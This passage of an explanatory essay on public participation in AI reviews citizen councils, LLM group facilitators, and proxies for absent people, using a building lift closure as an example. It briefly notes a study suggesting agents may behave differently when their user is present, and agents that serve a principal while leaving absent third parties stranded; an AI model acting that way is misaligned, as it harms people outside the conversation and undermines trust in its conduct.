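Participants could write their explanations in their own language, but they had to be able to read English, which excluded most of the world's population. OpenAI acknowledges that this biased the sample, and that its choice of requests shaped the answers. Someone who mainly worried about losing their job to AI could not easily have said so by ranking four replies. OpenAI also did not ask participants whether the final changes reflected what they had meant.

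In Sloane and colleagues' terms, both exercises were consultations, because the company decided what to do with the answers. OpenAI intends to continue collecting public feedback, and says in its account of its approach to the Model Spec that it is investing in collective alignment and similar methods.

### Which public?

Each method of collecting feedback reaches a different group of people. The researcher Jessica Dai held a small conference on this problem at the University of California, Berkeley, in August 2026. Her account, *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026), examines several groups that researchers treat as "the public".

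Users of AI systems are one source of input. Companies hold enormous numbers of their conversations, which show what they actually do with chatbots. But transcripts don't show why someone asked a question or what happened afterwards, and they leave out people who are affected by AI but don't use it. Dai mentions polls in which AI experts and users of Claude were mostly positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was mostly negative. A company that listened only to its users would have misjudged public opinion.

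Dai cites polls in which Americans viewed the construction of new data centres about as unfavourably as that of nuclear or coal power plants, or more so. She writes that people in San Francisco tend to dismiss this opposition as the result of misinformation. Someone who lives next to a planned data centre but has never used a chatbot is still an affected party, and usage data will not include them.

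Researchers can instead recruit people and ask them questions. This gives researchers more control over what they learn, but takes people out of the situations where they use AI. Dai also doubts that the people who sign up represent everyone else. Academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, which is less than the minimum wage in 30 American states, and the conference's participants weren't sure how this affects who takes part. Dai thinks polls are useful for detecting broad moods, but would not trust their results beyond the first digit. By that standard, a poll could show that most residents dislike the plan for the lift, but not whether support is 41 or 44 per cent.

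### Random selection and citizen councils

Inviting people at random is one way to avoid hearing only from those who come forward on their own. Organisers of a citizens' assembly usually write to a large random sample, ask who is willing to come, and then select a group from the volunteers that matches the population on traits such as age and gender. People still choose whether to accept, so the volunteers are not themselves a random sample.

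Suppose a city sends out 10,000 invitations to an assembly on AI. Forty per cent of its residents distrust the city council, and 2 per cent of those people accept, compared with 6 per cent of everyone else. The organisers get 80 volunteers who distrust the council and 360 who don't. If they fill 100 seats by matching age and gender, and distrust is equally common in every age group and gender, about 18 members will distrust the council, when there should be 40.

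The organisers can correct this by asking volunteers whether they trust the council and reserving 40 seats for those who don't. Quotas can therefore correct for more than demographics, if organisers know which attitudes affect attendance. But the 80 distrustful people who answered the council's letter may still differ from the 3,920 who threw it away, and weighting a survey leaves a similar gap. Random selection also makes little sense in a building with 20 households, where the assistant can contact everyone.

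Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a permanent American body of this kind. He objects that no formal democratic oversight shaped Claude's constitution or its equivalents at other companies. His People's AI Constitution Council would have 100 randomly selected members who represent the country, serve for two years, and begin with three months of AI briefings.

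The council would choose three constitutions from submissions by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public. A submission from the public would need 100,000 signatures. Developers could ignore the council's choices, but would then lose access to federal contracts that required one of the three constitutions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would test models trained on each one and recommend a review if AI capabilities changed.

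Frazier describes this as a sketch. It has a clear advantage over the laboratories' exercises because a company couldn't simply decline the consequences of the members' decision. But a two-year term with three months of training is a much greater commitment than filling in a survey. People with small children, insecure jobs or poor health would have good reason to say no, so the council might lose them even with a random draw. The members would also choose among finished documents, so they would find it hard to add something that mattered to them but appeared in none of the submissions.

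Another proposal, from the Citizens' Track on AI campaign, would involve many smaller groups. The campaign wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to have a place in international AI governance. Its organisers scheduled workshops for September 2026, online and in San Francisco and Washington, to design a toolkit for such assemblies. They say that community decisions about AI should draw on everyone those decisions affect. This is the all-affected principle again, and it raises the same problem of where to draw the line on who counts as affected.

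### Payment, trusted groups and open channels

Payment helps people who would like to take part but can't spare the time. In the calculus of voting, it offsets the time and effort of answering. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) held four workshops in Montréal for *Co-Producing AI*, and one participant said that monthly meetings would be possible only if the budget covered childcare and travel. That is sensible advice, but one person's remark doesn't show how many more people would come.

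The workshops show how hard it is to reach the people they discussed. The 20 participants (nine researchers, six people from industry and five civil-society advocates) concluded that the communities who live with an AI system should have more power over it. The advocates may have known those communities well, but the organizers had not recruited anyone simply as a resident.

Payment also doesn't help people who never heard about the meeting or are afraid to attend. An invitation from a person or group they already trust may work better. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, a researcher called "Sean" found that farmers feared AI would disrupt their way of working. He brought in agricultural extension workers, who advise farmers, as go-betweens, which helped him work with the farmers.

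In *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) used this approach on a larger scale. Over two years he worked with 30 community organisations in Montréal to find out what makes a public space inclusive. Their members' ideas produced 634 concepts, which he reduced to six criteria. People then made 37,710 comparisons between pictures of public spaces, and he used the results to adjust an image-generating model.

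Residents later gave 2,100 judgments comparing pictures from the original and adjusted models. They preferred the adjusted model 700 times and the original 300 times, and were neutral 1,100 times. The adjusted model was therefore favoured in 70 per cent of the judgments that expressed a preference, but more than half of all judgments were neutral. Mushkani treats the neutral answers as a reason for further discussion and doesn't try to remove them through training. Like the answer "same" in the delivery-van study, they could mean several things.

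The project shows that community groups can help produce enough data to change a model, but it had no comparison with ordinary recruitment, so it's unclear how many people would have taken part without them. Organisations also bring in the people they know. A tenants' group might persuade the frightened resident to answer the assistant, but would be less help with someone who has just moved in and knows nobody.

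Other people learn that a decision affects them only after it takes effect. Researchers usually recruit people before hearing from them, but Dai considers letting anyone report a problem without waiting to be recruited. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues also want communities to stay involved after deployment and help maintain the system. In the lift example, this would let the subtenant call a number on the first morning of the closure and ask for help with the stairs, even if they had not responded to any earlier request for input.

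An open channel is useful because people know much more about a closure once they are living with it. But it reveals harm only after the harm has begun, and most complaints come from people who know about the channel and expect somebody to act. If nobody called in the first week, the board couldn't conclude that everyone was managing.

### Does participation shift the burden onto affected people?

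All these remedies require effort from people who may already have too much to do. One activist in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, "Kayla", supports teaching the public about AI but worries that it moves responsibility from companies and regulators to individuals. She points out that nobody expects people to be experts on their kitchen appliances. Regulators and manufacturers are supposed to make sure the appliances are safe.

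Participation can shift blame as well as work onto the people affected. Another activist, "Katie", used to label data for a website that pays people for small tasks. She said that workers usually skipped long consent forms because time spent reading was unpaid. If something later went wrong, a company could say that the workers had agreed. Similarly, a board could hold a workshop on the lift, adopt a bad plan, and tell the resident stranded on the fifth floor that residents had helped to design it. Residents who stayed away would also get some of the blame for not speaking up.

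People who are left out still have to do the work, however. The creative professionals whom Elmqvist and colleagues studied had no contact with the developers of the AI tools they used, so they learned how the tools behaved by trial and error. They weren't paid for this work and had no influence over the result. Elmqvist and colleagues also argue that involving people early prevents expensive mistakes later. Their examples make this plausible, but they had no similar projects without participation for comparison.

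The best reply to the objection draws on the example of trade unions. Elmqvist and colleagues conclude that individual participation isn't enough and that gains from a single project depend on the goodwill of whoever provides the technology. A union or professional association can hire someone to read the documents, negotiate for people without time to attend, and complain if the company breaks its promises. Individual members then have much less to do, and it is harder for the company to blame them for the outcome.

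This answers the complaint about work better than the complaint about blame. To answer both, whoever makes the decision must stay responsible for it. If the assistant's plan leaves someone stranded, the board has to put that right even if every household attended the workshop. Unions can also leave people out, because they speak first for their members. The co-operative is already a collective body with rules, meetings and an elected board, but the subtenant is not a member.

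## How do current AI systems treat quiet and absent people?

Few of the quiet residents in the lift case have an organisation to speak for them, so the assistant may have to draw them out itself. Researchers have started to test whether language models can do this by adding a model to a group chat as a facilitator. A facilitator keeps the discussion on track and encourages people to contribute, but leaves the decision to the group. Most of the quiet people in these experiments say something, but less than the others.

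### What one quiet member can cost a group

Two of the experiments use a hidden-profile task, in which group members hold different information and need to combine it to find the best option. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three to choose among three candidates for a university post. They told participants that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings across ten attributes. Everyone saw the ratings for four attributes, and each member privately saw two more. The table shows the number of exceptional ratings.

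| Who could see the ratings | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| First member only | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Second member only | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Third member only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Candidate A is the best, but only the first member would think so before the discussion. If that member keeps quiet about the two private attributes, the group will count two exceptional ratings for A and three each for B and C, so A comes last. If the third member keeps quiet instead, A and B tie. The second member's silence does no harm, because A still leads without those ratings. A facilitator that doesn't know the ratings can't tell which of the three members it most needs to hear from.

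### More information but no better decisions

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) reports the larger of the two hidden-profile experiments, with 1,475 people in 281 groups. Five members of each group had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. The researchers scored each of the ten facts about a city as 1 if it was favourable, 0 if neutral and −1 if unfavourable. With all the facts, Eldoron scored 6 and its nearest rival, Myloria, scored 2. But every member started with a selection of facts that favoured Myloria.

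The researchers randomly assigned 70 or 71 groups to each of four conditions. Some groups had no facilitator, and some saw a single message encouraging everyone to share what they knew. In the other two conditions, the facilitator was either a sixth participant or the language model GPT-4o, which posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. Neither kind of facilitator received any facts about the cities.

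| Share of groups in which… | No facilitator | One message | Human facilitator | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| The facts that members shared favoured Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| The group chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups without a facilitator, a difference of 0.61 standard deviations. They also mentioned more than the groups in the other two conditions. The quietest members seem to account for much of the gain, since GPT-4o increased the number of new facts from the member who contributed the fewest but not from the member who contributed the most. It may have done this by addressing particular members, which it did in 68 per cent of its messages, compared with 25 per cent for the human facilitators. The evidence that more groups heard from everyone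 is weaker than the evidence on the number of facts, because it comes from an exploratory test that only just reached statistical significance.

The extra facts did not lead to better decisions. In 63 per cent of the GPT-4o groups, the facts members shared favoured Eldoron, yet only 23 per cent of the groups chose it. The groups' choices followed information about Myloria more closely than information about Eldoron, perhaps because every member had initially preferred Myloria. The differences in the last row of the table could easily be due to chance. But the percentages imply a 95 per cent interval from about 23 points worse than no facilitator to 6 points better, so GPT-4o is unlikely to have greatly improved the decisions.

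Participants rated GPT-4o 0.38 points more distracting than the human facilitators on a five-point scale. Its messages averaged 79 words, while the human facilitators' averaged nine. Some people welcomed the reminder to contribute, but one felt "a bit pressured" and thought the facilitator had singled them out.

Similarly, an assistant could persuade a quiet resident to explain why they need the lift, but neighbours who had already settled on the six-week closure might give the explanation little weight.

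### When facilitation did help

In the experiment by Córdova and colleagues, with 414 people in 138 groups, facilitation improved decisions. A third of the groups had no facilitator, a third had one whose messages everybody saw, and a third had a private facilitator for each member. The facilitator, GPT-5, checked for new messages every ten seconds and scored three possible responses from 0 to 100 for helpfulness: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, or a challenge to an emerging agreement. It sent the best one only if it scored above 70. It had no access to the candidates' ratings except those that members mentioned.

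Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (33 per cent) unanimously chose the best candidate, compared with 26 of 46 (57 per cent) with each kind of facilitator. The odds of success were 2.69 times as high with each kind, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 6.28, so the benefit could be very large or quite small.

The experiment can't show that nudging quiet members helped, because nearly everyone with a facilitator saw a summary, but only 22 per cent of those with a private one received a nudge. The amount members wrote was also about equally uneven in all three conditions. Groups with a shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 of the best candidate's six private attributes, compared with 1.7 in groups without one. Private facilitators produced no significant increase, yet their groups made just as many correct decisions.

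Part of the gain may also come from how the researchers measured success. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and facilitated groups were much more likely to vote unanimously for a candidate. A group in which only two members chose the best candidate would have failed here but passed under the majority rule that Alsobay and colleagues used. Some facilitators may therefore have helped a group settle its last disagreement rather than find the right answer.

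Several other differences could explain why groups made better decisions in only one of the experiments. One of the three members in each hiring group started with the right answer, whereas all five members of each city group started with the same wrong one. The hiring groups knew exactly how to score the candidates, and each member could earn a $1.50 bonus if the group unanimously chose the best one. They also had a newer model, which intervened only when it predicted that doing so would help. Neither experiment varied these features separately, so the results don't show which of them mattered.

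### Does a facilitator include people or only make them feel included?

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied a decision with no right answer. Groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide a donation among three charities, and the researchers donated $7,200 based on the results. Each participant privately recorded a preferred split before and after the discussion.

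One experiment with 204 people compared facilitators built on three different models. A larger experiment with 675 people in 225 groups compared two styles of facilitator. Each group had one discussion without a facilitator, one with a facilitator that summarised, and one with a facilitator that looked for problems such as hasty agreement or a member staying quiet.

Discussion raised agreement, measured on a scale from 0 to 100, by an average of 28.9 points without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summariser and 26.4 with the problem-spotter. The differences between facilitated and unfacilitated discussions were not statistically significant. The facilitators also had little room to raise agreement further, since the median score after an unfacilitated discussion was already 100.

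Participants preferred having a facilitator anyway. Among those who did, 196 comments praised its inclusiveness, for instance because it "made sure everyone was heard". But messages were spread about as unevenly among group members as they were without one. The average variance within a group was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summariser and 2.14 with the problem-spotter. Each group also sent slightly fewer messages, 14 instead of 15. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion".

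That may be a little too strong. Participants' average rating of how far they felt heard was 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either kind, so overall they didn't report feeling more included. The praise came from the people who liked the facilitators. Message counts also can't show whether a facilitator got the others to take a quiet member's point seriously. And the groups had little inequality to correct, because people sent about five messages each, and the variance implies that they typically differed from their group's average by only about 1.5 messages.

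The comparison of models suggests that a wordy facilitator can lead people to contribute less. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 539 words per discussion, and the people in its groups sent 10.3 messages between them. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku wrote 226 words, and its groups sent 12.4 messages. Yet participants liked Haiku least of the three models. A developer who chooses a facilitator by popularity could therefore pick one that leaves hesitant people less time to type.

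### A facilitator that learned when to hold back

People wrote the instructions for all of these facilitators. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) instead had language models work out most of the rules from records of real discussions.

1. The researchers recruited 144 groups of three. Each group discussed a policy, negotiated over money and chose a charity, with a facilitator that followed instructions the researchers had written for each task.
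2. One language model read some of the transcripts, along with participants' feedback, and drew lessons from them. Another turned the lessons into rules.
3. A further model judged whether the facilitator's next move was better under the new rules or the old ones. The researchers had adjusted this judge until it agreed with the majority of a human panel on 80 per cent of 50 test cases.
4. The process kept rules that helped and removed those that did harm or went unused. After 30 rounds, 53 rules remained.
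5. The researchers then tried the learned facilitator on 154 new groups.

The learned facilitator scored 61.4 per cent against the researchers' instructions, where 50 per cent would be a draw, on 736 moments from conversations that the models hadn't learned from. It won 61 to 65 per cent of the time when it relied on its rules about how to intervene, which include inviting quieter members and asking one person one question, and 74 to 84 per cent when it relied on its rules about holding back. The judge therefore seems to have favoured restraint more than drawing people out.

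With the new groups, the learned facilitator took about 25 per cent fewer turns than the original ones. Participants reported less friction (1.42 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.60) and felt slightly more comfortable speaking. Their rating for feeling heard rose only from 4.35 to 4.40, which could be chance, and they sent slightly fewer messages. The facilitator said less without making people feel ignored, but there is no evidence that it got quieter participants to contribute more.

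Even these differences may have other causes, since the new groups took part in a separate study and started with less favourable attitudes towards AI facilitation. Every group in both studies had a facilitator, so the comparison can't show whether having one was better than having none.

Holding back may also have left more mistakes uncorrected. The number of deals in which the shares added up to less than the available money rose from 3 of 130 to 12 of 138. Liu and colleagues treat this increase as suggestive because it was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

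The paper also acknowledges that its judge assessed each moment separately, without considering how people would experience a facilitator that stayed silent for a long time. This is a particular problem for quiet members. Waiting a little longer for someone to speak may be right at any given moment, but if the facilitator always waits, the discussion may end before that person has spoken.

### Can these systems tell reluctance from having nothing to add?

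None of the four facilitation studies shows that a system can distinguish people who are reluctant to speak from people who have nothing to add.

Córdova and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to treat the case for a nudge as stronger if a participant hasn't spoken in the last eight to ten lines, or has spoken only in general terms. The transcript shows when either happens, but not why, so a member who is afraid to disagree could get the same nudge as one who has already said everything they know.

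The problem-spotting facilitator in the charity study came closest. It had one label for low engagement, such as one-word answers, and another for uneven participation, such as one or two people dominating while the third stays quiet. In 2,977 assessments, it recorded low engagement 84 times and uneven participation 277 times. It usually responded to low engagement by asking for brief reasons, and to uneven participation by inviting the quiet member to speak. But the labels describe how a conversation looks, and reluctance could produce either pattern. At a residents' meeting, someone who fears the chair might answer "fine" to everything or say nothing.

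Liu and colleagues had a judge classify each conversation as productive, shallow, confused, stalled, unproductive or settled. These categories describe the group, but a discussion can be productive for two people while the third is too nervous to join in.

The researchers had little opportunity to study the difference with these tasks. In the hiring task, every member held private information, so a quiet member always had something to add until they shared it. Participants were strangers who met online, and nobody had the kind of power over them that the chair has over a resident.

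The researchers also excluded the people who most resemble the eight households in the lift case. Both hidden-profile experiments left out any group in which someone sent no messages. Córdova and colleagues dropped four groups for that reason and another 42 because somebody didn't cast a final vote. Parisi and colleagues excluded the whole group if a member dropped out. These rules are sensible for a controlled experiment, but they mean we can learn little from the results about people who never respond.

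To test for reluctance directly, researchers could give useful information to only some participants and make it risky for some to speak by letting another member reduce their pay. A good facilitator would leave people alone if they had nothing to add and offer those at risk a private way to answer.

The hiring experiment partly tested that last idea with its private facilitators. Groups with private facilitators made as many correct decisions as groups with shared ones, but participants rated the private facilitators lower on seven of eight measures, and some disliked that each member received different messages. People with nothing to fear may see little benefit in privacy, but the frightened resident might value it much more if the chair couldn't read the conversation.

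A simpler approach would be to ask people for their views before the discussion begins. Participants in both the hiring and charity experiments privately recorded a choice in this way. If the lift assistant did the same with residents, it would have a record of what a resident wanted even if that person said nothing in the meeting. It would still have to protect the answers, and it would have none from residents who didn't fill in the form.

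### What happens to people who are not in the conversation?

A facilitator can see when somebody in the chat has gone quiet, but it may get no sign that a person is absent. The learned rules in the study by Liu and colleagues cover one kind of absence, when a member leaves partway through. Under these rules, the facilitator should identify who has left, set aside any agreement that is no longer possible, and help the others finish. The judge preferred the facilitator's moves under these rules in 63 of the 70 cases where it had a preference.

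Those steps mainly help the people who stay. Liu and colleagues don't describe any step for finding out what the person who left had wanted. Their negotiation task also counted a deal as a success if two of the three parties agreed to share the money and left the third with nothing. An assistant that judged its work on the lift the same way could report success once enough residents agreed, whatever happened to the rest.

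The charity study shows how a facilitator can affect people who are not in the conversation. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less of the money with the problem-spotter than they did without a facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summariser. Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators made unusual proposals seem more legitimate by repeating them.

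The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, and comparing nine charities under two facilitators gives 18 chances of a false positive. But the reported p-values are below 0.001, so the result would remain significant after a standard correction for 18 comparisons. The women the charity helps could not notice the change or object to it, and the researchers would have missed it too if they had looked only at how much the groups agreed.

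People who have an agent may also do worse when they are absent. In an October 2026 study of AI agents in negotiation, which covered 11,200 runs of seven games with eight models, parties whose user was present earned 13.7 per cent more. This may be because users supply useful information or instructions, or because an agent behaves differently when its user is there, even if the user contributes nothing.

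The study's "passive user" control separates the effect of a user's presence from the effect of their input. If agents do just as well for a passive user as for an active one, an absent person loses something that better information alone wouldn't restore. If a passive user has no advantage over an absent one, the assistant could make up for much of the loss by collecting the absent person's instructions beforehand. For the resident in hospital, that would mean calling the ward before negotiations with the engineers begin.

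People outside a conversation may see the effects of an AI system's actions without having had any chance to influence them. A September 2026 analysis found that visible effects on third parties rarely came with notice or a way to object. The subtenant, for example, would learn of the lift closure from a sign on the lift door on the first morning, too late to ask for different weeks.

Benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, only partly measure how AI systems treat quiet and absent people. The meeting task in the multi-user benchmark that Yang and colleagues published in April 2026 tests whether a model notices when someone hasn't answered, but only for people already on its list.

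A loyalty benchmark, such as the one that appeared in June 2026, scores an agent on how well it serves its principal, so a high score is not evidence that the agent will consult anyone else. The lift assistant could be completely loyal to the co-operative and get it an excellent price for six weeks of work that would leave the subtenant stranded.

More generally, deployed agents lack a model of whom they serve and whom they affect.

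### Which abilities have researchers measured?

The table sets out what these experiments and benchmarks measure, and what the same ability would involve in the lift case.

| Ability | What it would mean for the lift | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that a listed person hasn't answered | Seeing that eight of the 20 households have given no preference | Measured in simulated meeting planning |
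| Getting quieter people to share what they know | Learning that a resident can't manage the stairs | Measured, and Alsobay and colleagues found an increase |
| Helping a group use what they share | Getting neighbours to take that resident's needs into account | Measured, with better decisions in one of two experiments |
| Telling reluctance from having nothing to add | Treating the frightened resident differently from the one who left it to the others | Not measured |
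| Getting an answer from someone who has sent no messages | Reaching the two households that missed the email | Not measured in the facilitation experiments |
| Noticing an affected person who is on no list | Asking whether anyone lives in the building who isn't a member | Not measured |

An assistant needs the last of these abilities before it can use most of the others, because it can't remind, encourage or protect someone it doesn't know about. This ability is also harder to test. In a meeting task, the researcher can check whether the model has asked everyone on the list. To test whether it notices someone who isn't on the list, the researcher has to leave a clue and decide what a sensible assistant would conclude from it.

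For example, the assistant's files could include an old email that mentions a sublet flat. The test would measure whether the assistant asks who lives there before it books the engineers. Some versions should have no subtenant and no such clue, and the assistant should lose marks for needless questions. Otherwise it could pass by writing to the whole street, even though its duty to ask depends on what is at stake. The researchers would also need versions with less obvious clues, such as a second surname on a parcel notice, because in real buildings there is rarely a clear sign that someone is missing from the mailing list.

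## Who can speak for people who cannot answer?

Suppose the assistant calls the hospital and learns that the resident there has had a stroke and can't communicate. Sending another message would be pointless, so the assistant needs a proxy, which is a person, institution or model that stands in for someone who does not speak. Doctors often need proxies, usually with far more at stake than a lift, and medicine has detailed rules for them.

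### The order that doctors follow

When patients cannot decide for themselves, a surrogate decides on their behalf. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes the usual order of standards:

1. **The patient's own instructions.** If the patient left an advance directive while still able to decide, the surrogate follows it.
2. **Substituted judgment.** Without a directive, the surrogate tries to work out what the patient would have chosen in the present circumstances, using their past decisions and values.
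3. **Best interests.** If nobody knows enough about the patient's wishes, or the patient has never been able to make such decisions, the surrogate chooses what would be best for them. This usually means general goods such as comfort and recovery.

The patient's wishes come before their welfare because a competent patient may refuse treatment that would help them, and the usual view is that patients keep this right after they lose capacity.

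If the resident in hospital had once emailed the board asking it never to close the lift in winter, that email would count as an instruction. Without such an email, the assistant could ask the resident's daughter what her parent would have said. If nobody knew the resident well, it could still assume that someone coming home after a stroke will need a way to get upstairs.

The AMA, the largest association of American doctors, tells its members to turn first to the surrogate the patient named, and otherwise to family or someone close to the patient. Doctors should consult an ethics committee if the surrogate's decision seems mainly to benefit the surrogate or somebody else. A son who will pay part of the bill for the lift, for instance, might favour the cheapest plan. The AMA also wants doctors to involve patients as far as their condition allows. A resident who can't understand a contract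 may still be able to point to one of two months on a calendar.

The order is harder to defend when a patient's values have changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who identifies with her intellect and writes that nobody should prolong her life if she develops dementia. When she does, she no longer cares about her intellect and enjoys gardening and music. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin would follow her earlier wishes once she can no longer run her life by her own convictions. Agnieszka Jaworska disagrees because she thinks a patient who still values something, such as her family, keeps her authority even if she needs help to act on that value.

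A resident might similarly have sworn never to use a stair lift, then developed dementia and come to enjoy riding one to see a neighbour. Jaworska's view seems better here, because taking away the stair lift would spoil the resident's afternoons for the sake of a preference she no longer has.

### When the law presumes consent

The law sometimes allows people to act on what someone would have agreed to. In *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, Simons distinguishes three kinds of consent in American tort law, which covers wrongs such as trespass and battery. Actual consent is a person's willingness to let something happen. Apparent consent protects someone who reasonably but mistakenly believes the other person is willing. Hypothetical or presumed consent applies when someone knows there is no actual consent, perhaps because the other person is unconscious, but has no reason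 to think that person would have refused.

Simons calls actual consent the "gold standard" and would allow the other kinds only when actual consent is unavailable. He also warns against defining actual consent as what a person would have said if asked, because people would then count as consenting to many things while asleep.

In a medical emergency, doctors may start treatment without consent if the decision is urgent, the patient can't take part and no surrogate is available. The AMA then expects them to inform the patient or surrogate as soon as possible, and to get consent for any further treatment.

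If a pipe bursts in the flat of the resident in hospital, the co-operative can presume consent to go in and turn off the water. It can't presume consent to run a cable through the flat, because that can wait until the resident or a surrogate answers. It also can't presume the subtenant's consent, because the subtenant is at home and someone could knock on the door and ask.

### How well do surrogates know what patients want?

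Substituted judgment assumes that surrogates can predict what patients would choose. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review, found 16 studies that had tested this. In these studies, researchers described an illness to patients, asked which treatments they would accept, and separately asked their surrogates to predict the answers. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) report in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* that surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time, across 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs.

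Surrogates chosen by the patient were no better at predicting the patient's wishes than next of kin appointed under state law, and several studies found that doctors did worse than either. Discussing those wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy overall, although some studies found that it did. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists one study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had discussed preferences with the patient were noticeably more accurate. Across the dementia studies it collects, median accuracy was 71 per cent, with a range from 33 to 100.

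Surrogates are more reliable than a coin toss at answering yes-or-no questions about what a patient would want. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* therefore understates their accuracy if that is what it means by claiming they are no more reliable than chance. But surrogates were only about as accurate as a rule that uses no information about the individual patient. Shalowitz and colleagues based the rule on what most Americans say they want. It predicts that patients will accept life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1 per cent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse it. In scenarios where the researchers could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and surrogates 78.4 per cent.

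Two equally accurate ways of deciding for others can harm different people when they are wrong. In one survey, 75 per cent of American adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. If the wishes of 100 patients in such a coma match the survey, a rule that treats them all as refusing is right about 75 and wrong about the other 25. Surrogates who were right three-quarters of the time about both groups would be just as accurate overall, but they would correctly identify about 19 of the 25 patients who wanted to live. A proxy that relies on averages always makes its mistakes about people who differ from the majority.

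Surrogates' own attitudes also affect their answers. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates believed in following their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely set aside their own. The researchers suggest that some errors occur because the two partners differ in how willing they are to take risks. According to a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30 per cent of patients change their treatment preferences in unpredictable ways, so even a perfect record of past wishes would sometimes give the wrong answer.

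### Patient preference predictors

If a crude rule can predict a patient's wishes as well as a relative can, a better rule might predict them more accurately. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* credits Annette Rid and David Wendler with the first formal proposal for a patient preference predictor, in 2014. They suggested surveying large numbers of people about their backgrounds, values and treatment preferences, then using the results to estimate what a particular patient would want.

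Critics objected that this would treat patients as members of a demographic group. Brian Earp and colleagues responded in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) with an entirely theoretical proposal to train a language model further on text written by or about the patient. They hoped this system, which they called the P4, would be more accurate than a surrogate and would reflect the patient's own values.

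Georg Starke and Ralf Jox doubted that a P4 could soon overcome its technical problems, but later helped to build something similar. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used information that hospitals are likely to hold, and a third used more detail about personal preferences. All three predicted the answers better than the participants' partners did, with an accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent. Even the most accurate model was wrong for about three people in ten, on one of the most familiar questions in medicine. The study did not test a language model trained on someone's own writing. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues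 say they are still working on a full prototype of the P4.

Earp and colleagues also concede that nobody can fully confirm a prediction of what a patient would have wanted. The patient may have left no record, can't answer now, and may die. A patient who recovers may have been changed by the illness, so their opinion afterwards doesn't prove what they would have said before it. Earp and colleagues would therefore test predictors on competent people with hypothetical scenarios, as researchers already do with surrogates. They would also study people who are close to losing capacity and, where possible, ask them again after they recover.

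*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that a model is unnecessary if there is good evidence of what the patient wanted, because relatives and doctors can use that evidence themselves, and unhelpful if there isn't, because the model has nothing personal to learn from. But many patients fall between these two cases. A patient may have left ten years of emails that reveal a good deal about how they live, but no relative has time to read them in an emergency. A model could find the relevant passages and show them to the surrogate, who could judge them without having to trust the model's prediction.

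Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) attributes this partly to cultural differences and partly to historical mistrust. A system trained on such records to predict what patients would choose could treat a patient's fear that doctors will give up too soon as a wish for every possible treatment.

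Surrogates seem to welcome advice but want to keep control. Of 26 experienced surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 supported the idea of a tool that predicts patients' preferences. Many thought that surrogates should decide how to use it, and some worried that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care. The other five wouldn't use one because they decided according to the patient's best interests.

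A predictor may be most useful while the patient can still correct it. Earp and colleagues discuss a suggestion that a P4 could draft an advance directive for the person to edit and approve. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people to train an AI agent to be their proxy for future care. They studied how people coped with the task and which features they wanted, but not whether the agent chose correctly. The same idea would work for the lift. The assistant could draft a short statement of what each resident needs during building work, and residents could correct it while they are well. The assistant would then have their own instructions when they can't reply.

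### Language models that answer in people's place

Outside medicine, researchers have used language models to answer whole surveys on people's behalf. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues held two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. They gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer as that person would. The participants also answered the questions themselves, then did so again two weeks later. The researchers scored each agent with the ratio

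$$\text{normalised accuracy}=\frac{\text{share of answers that the agent matched}}{\text{share of answers that the person repeated}}$$

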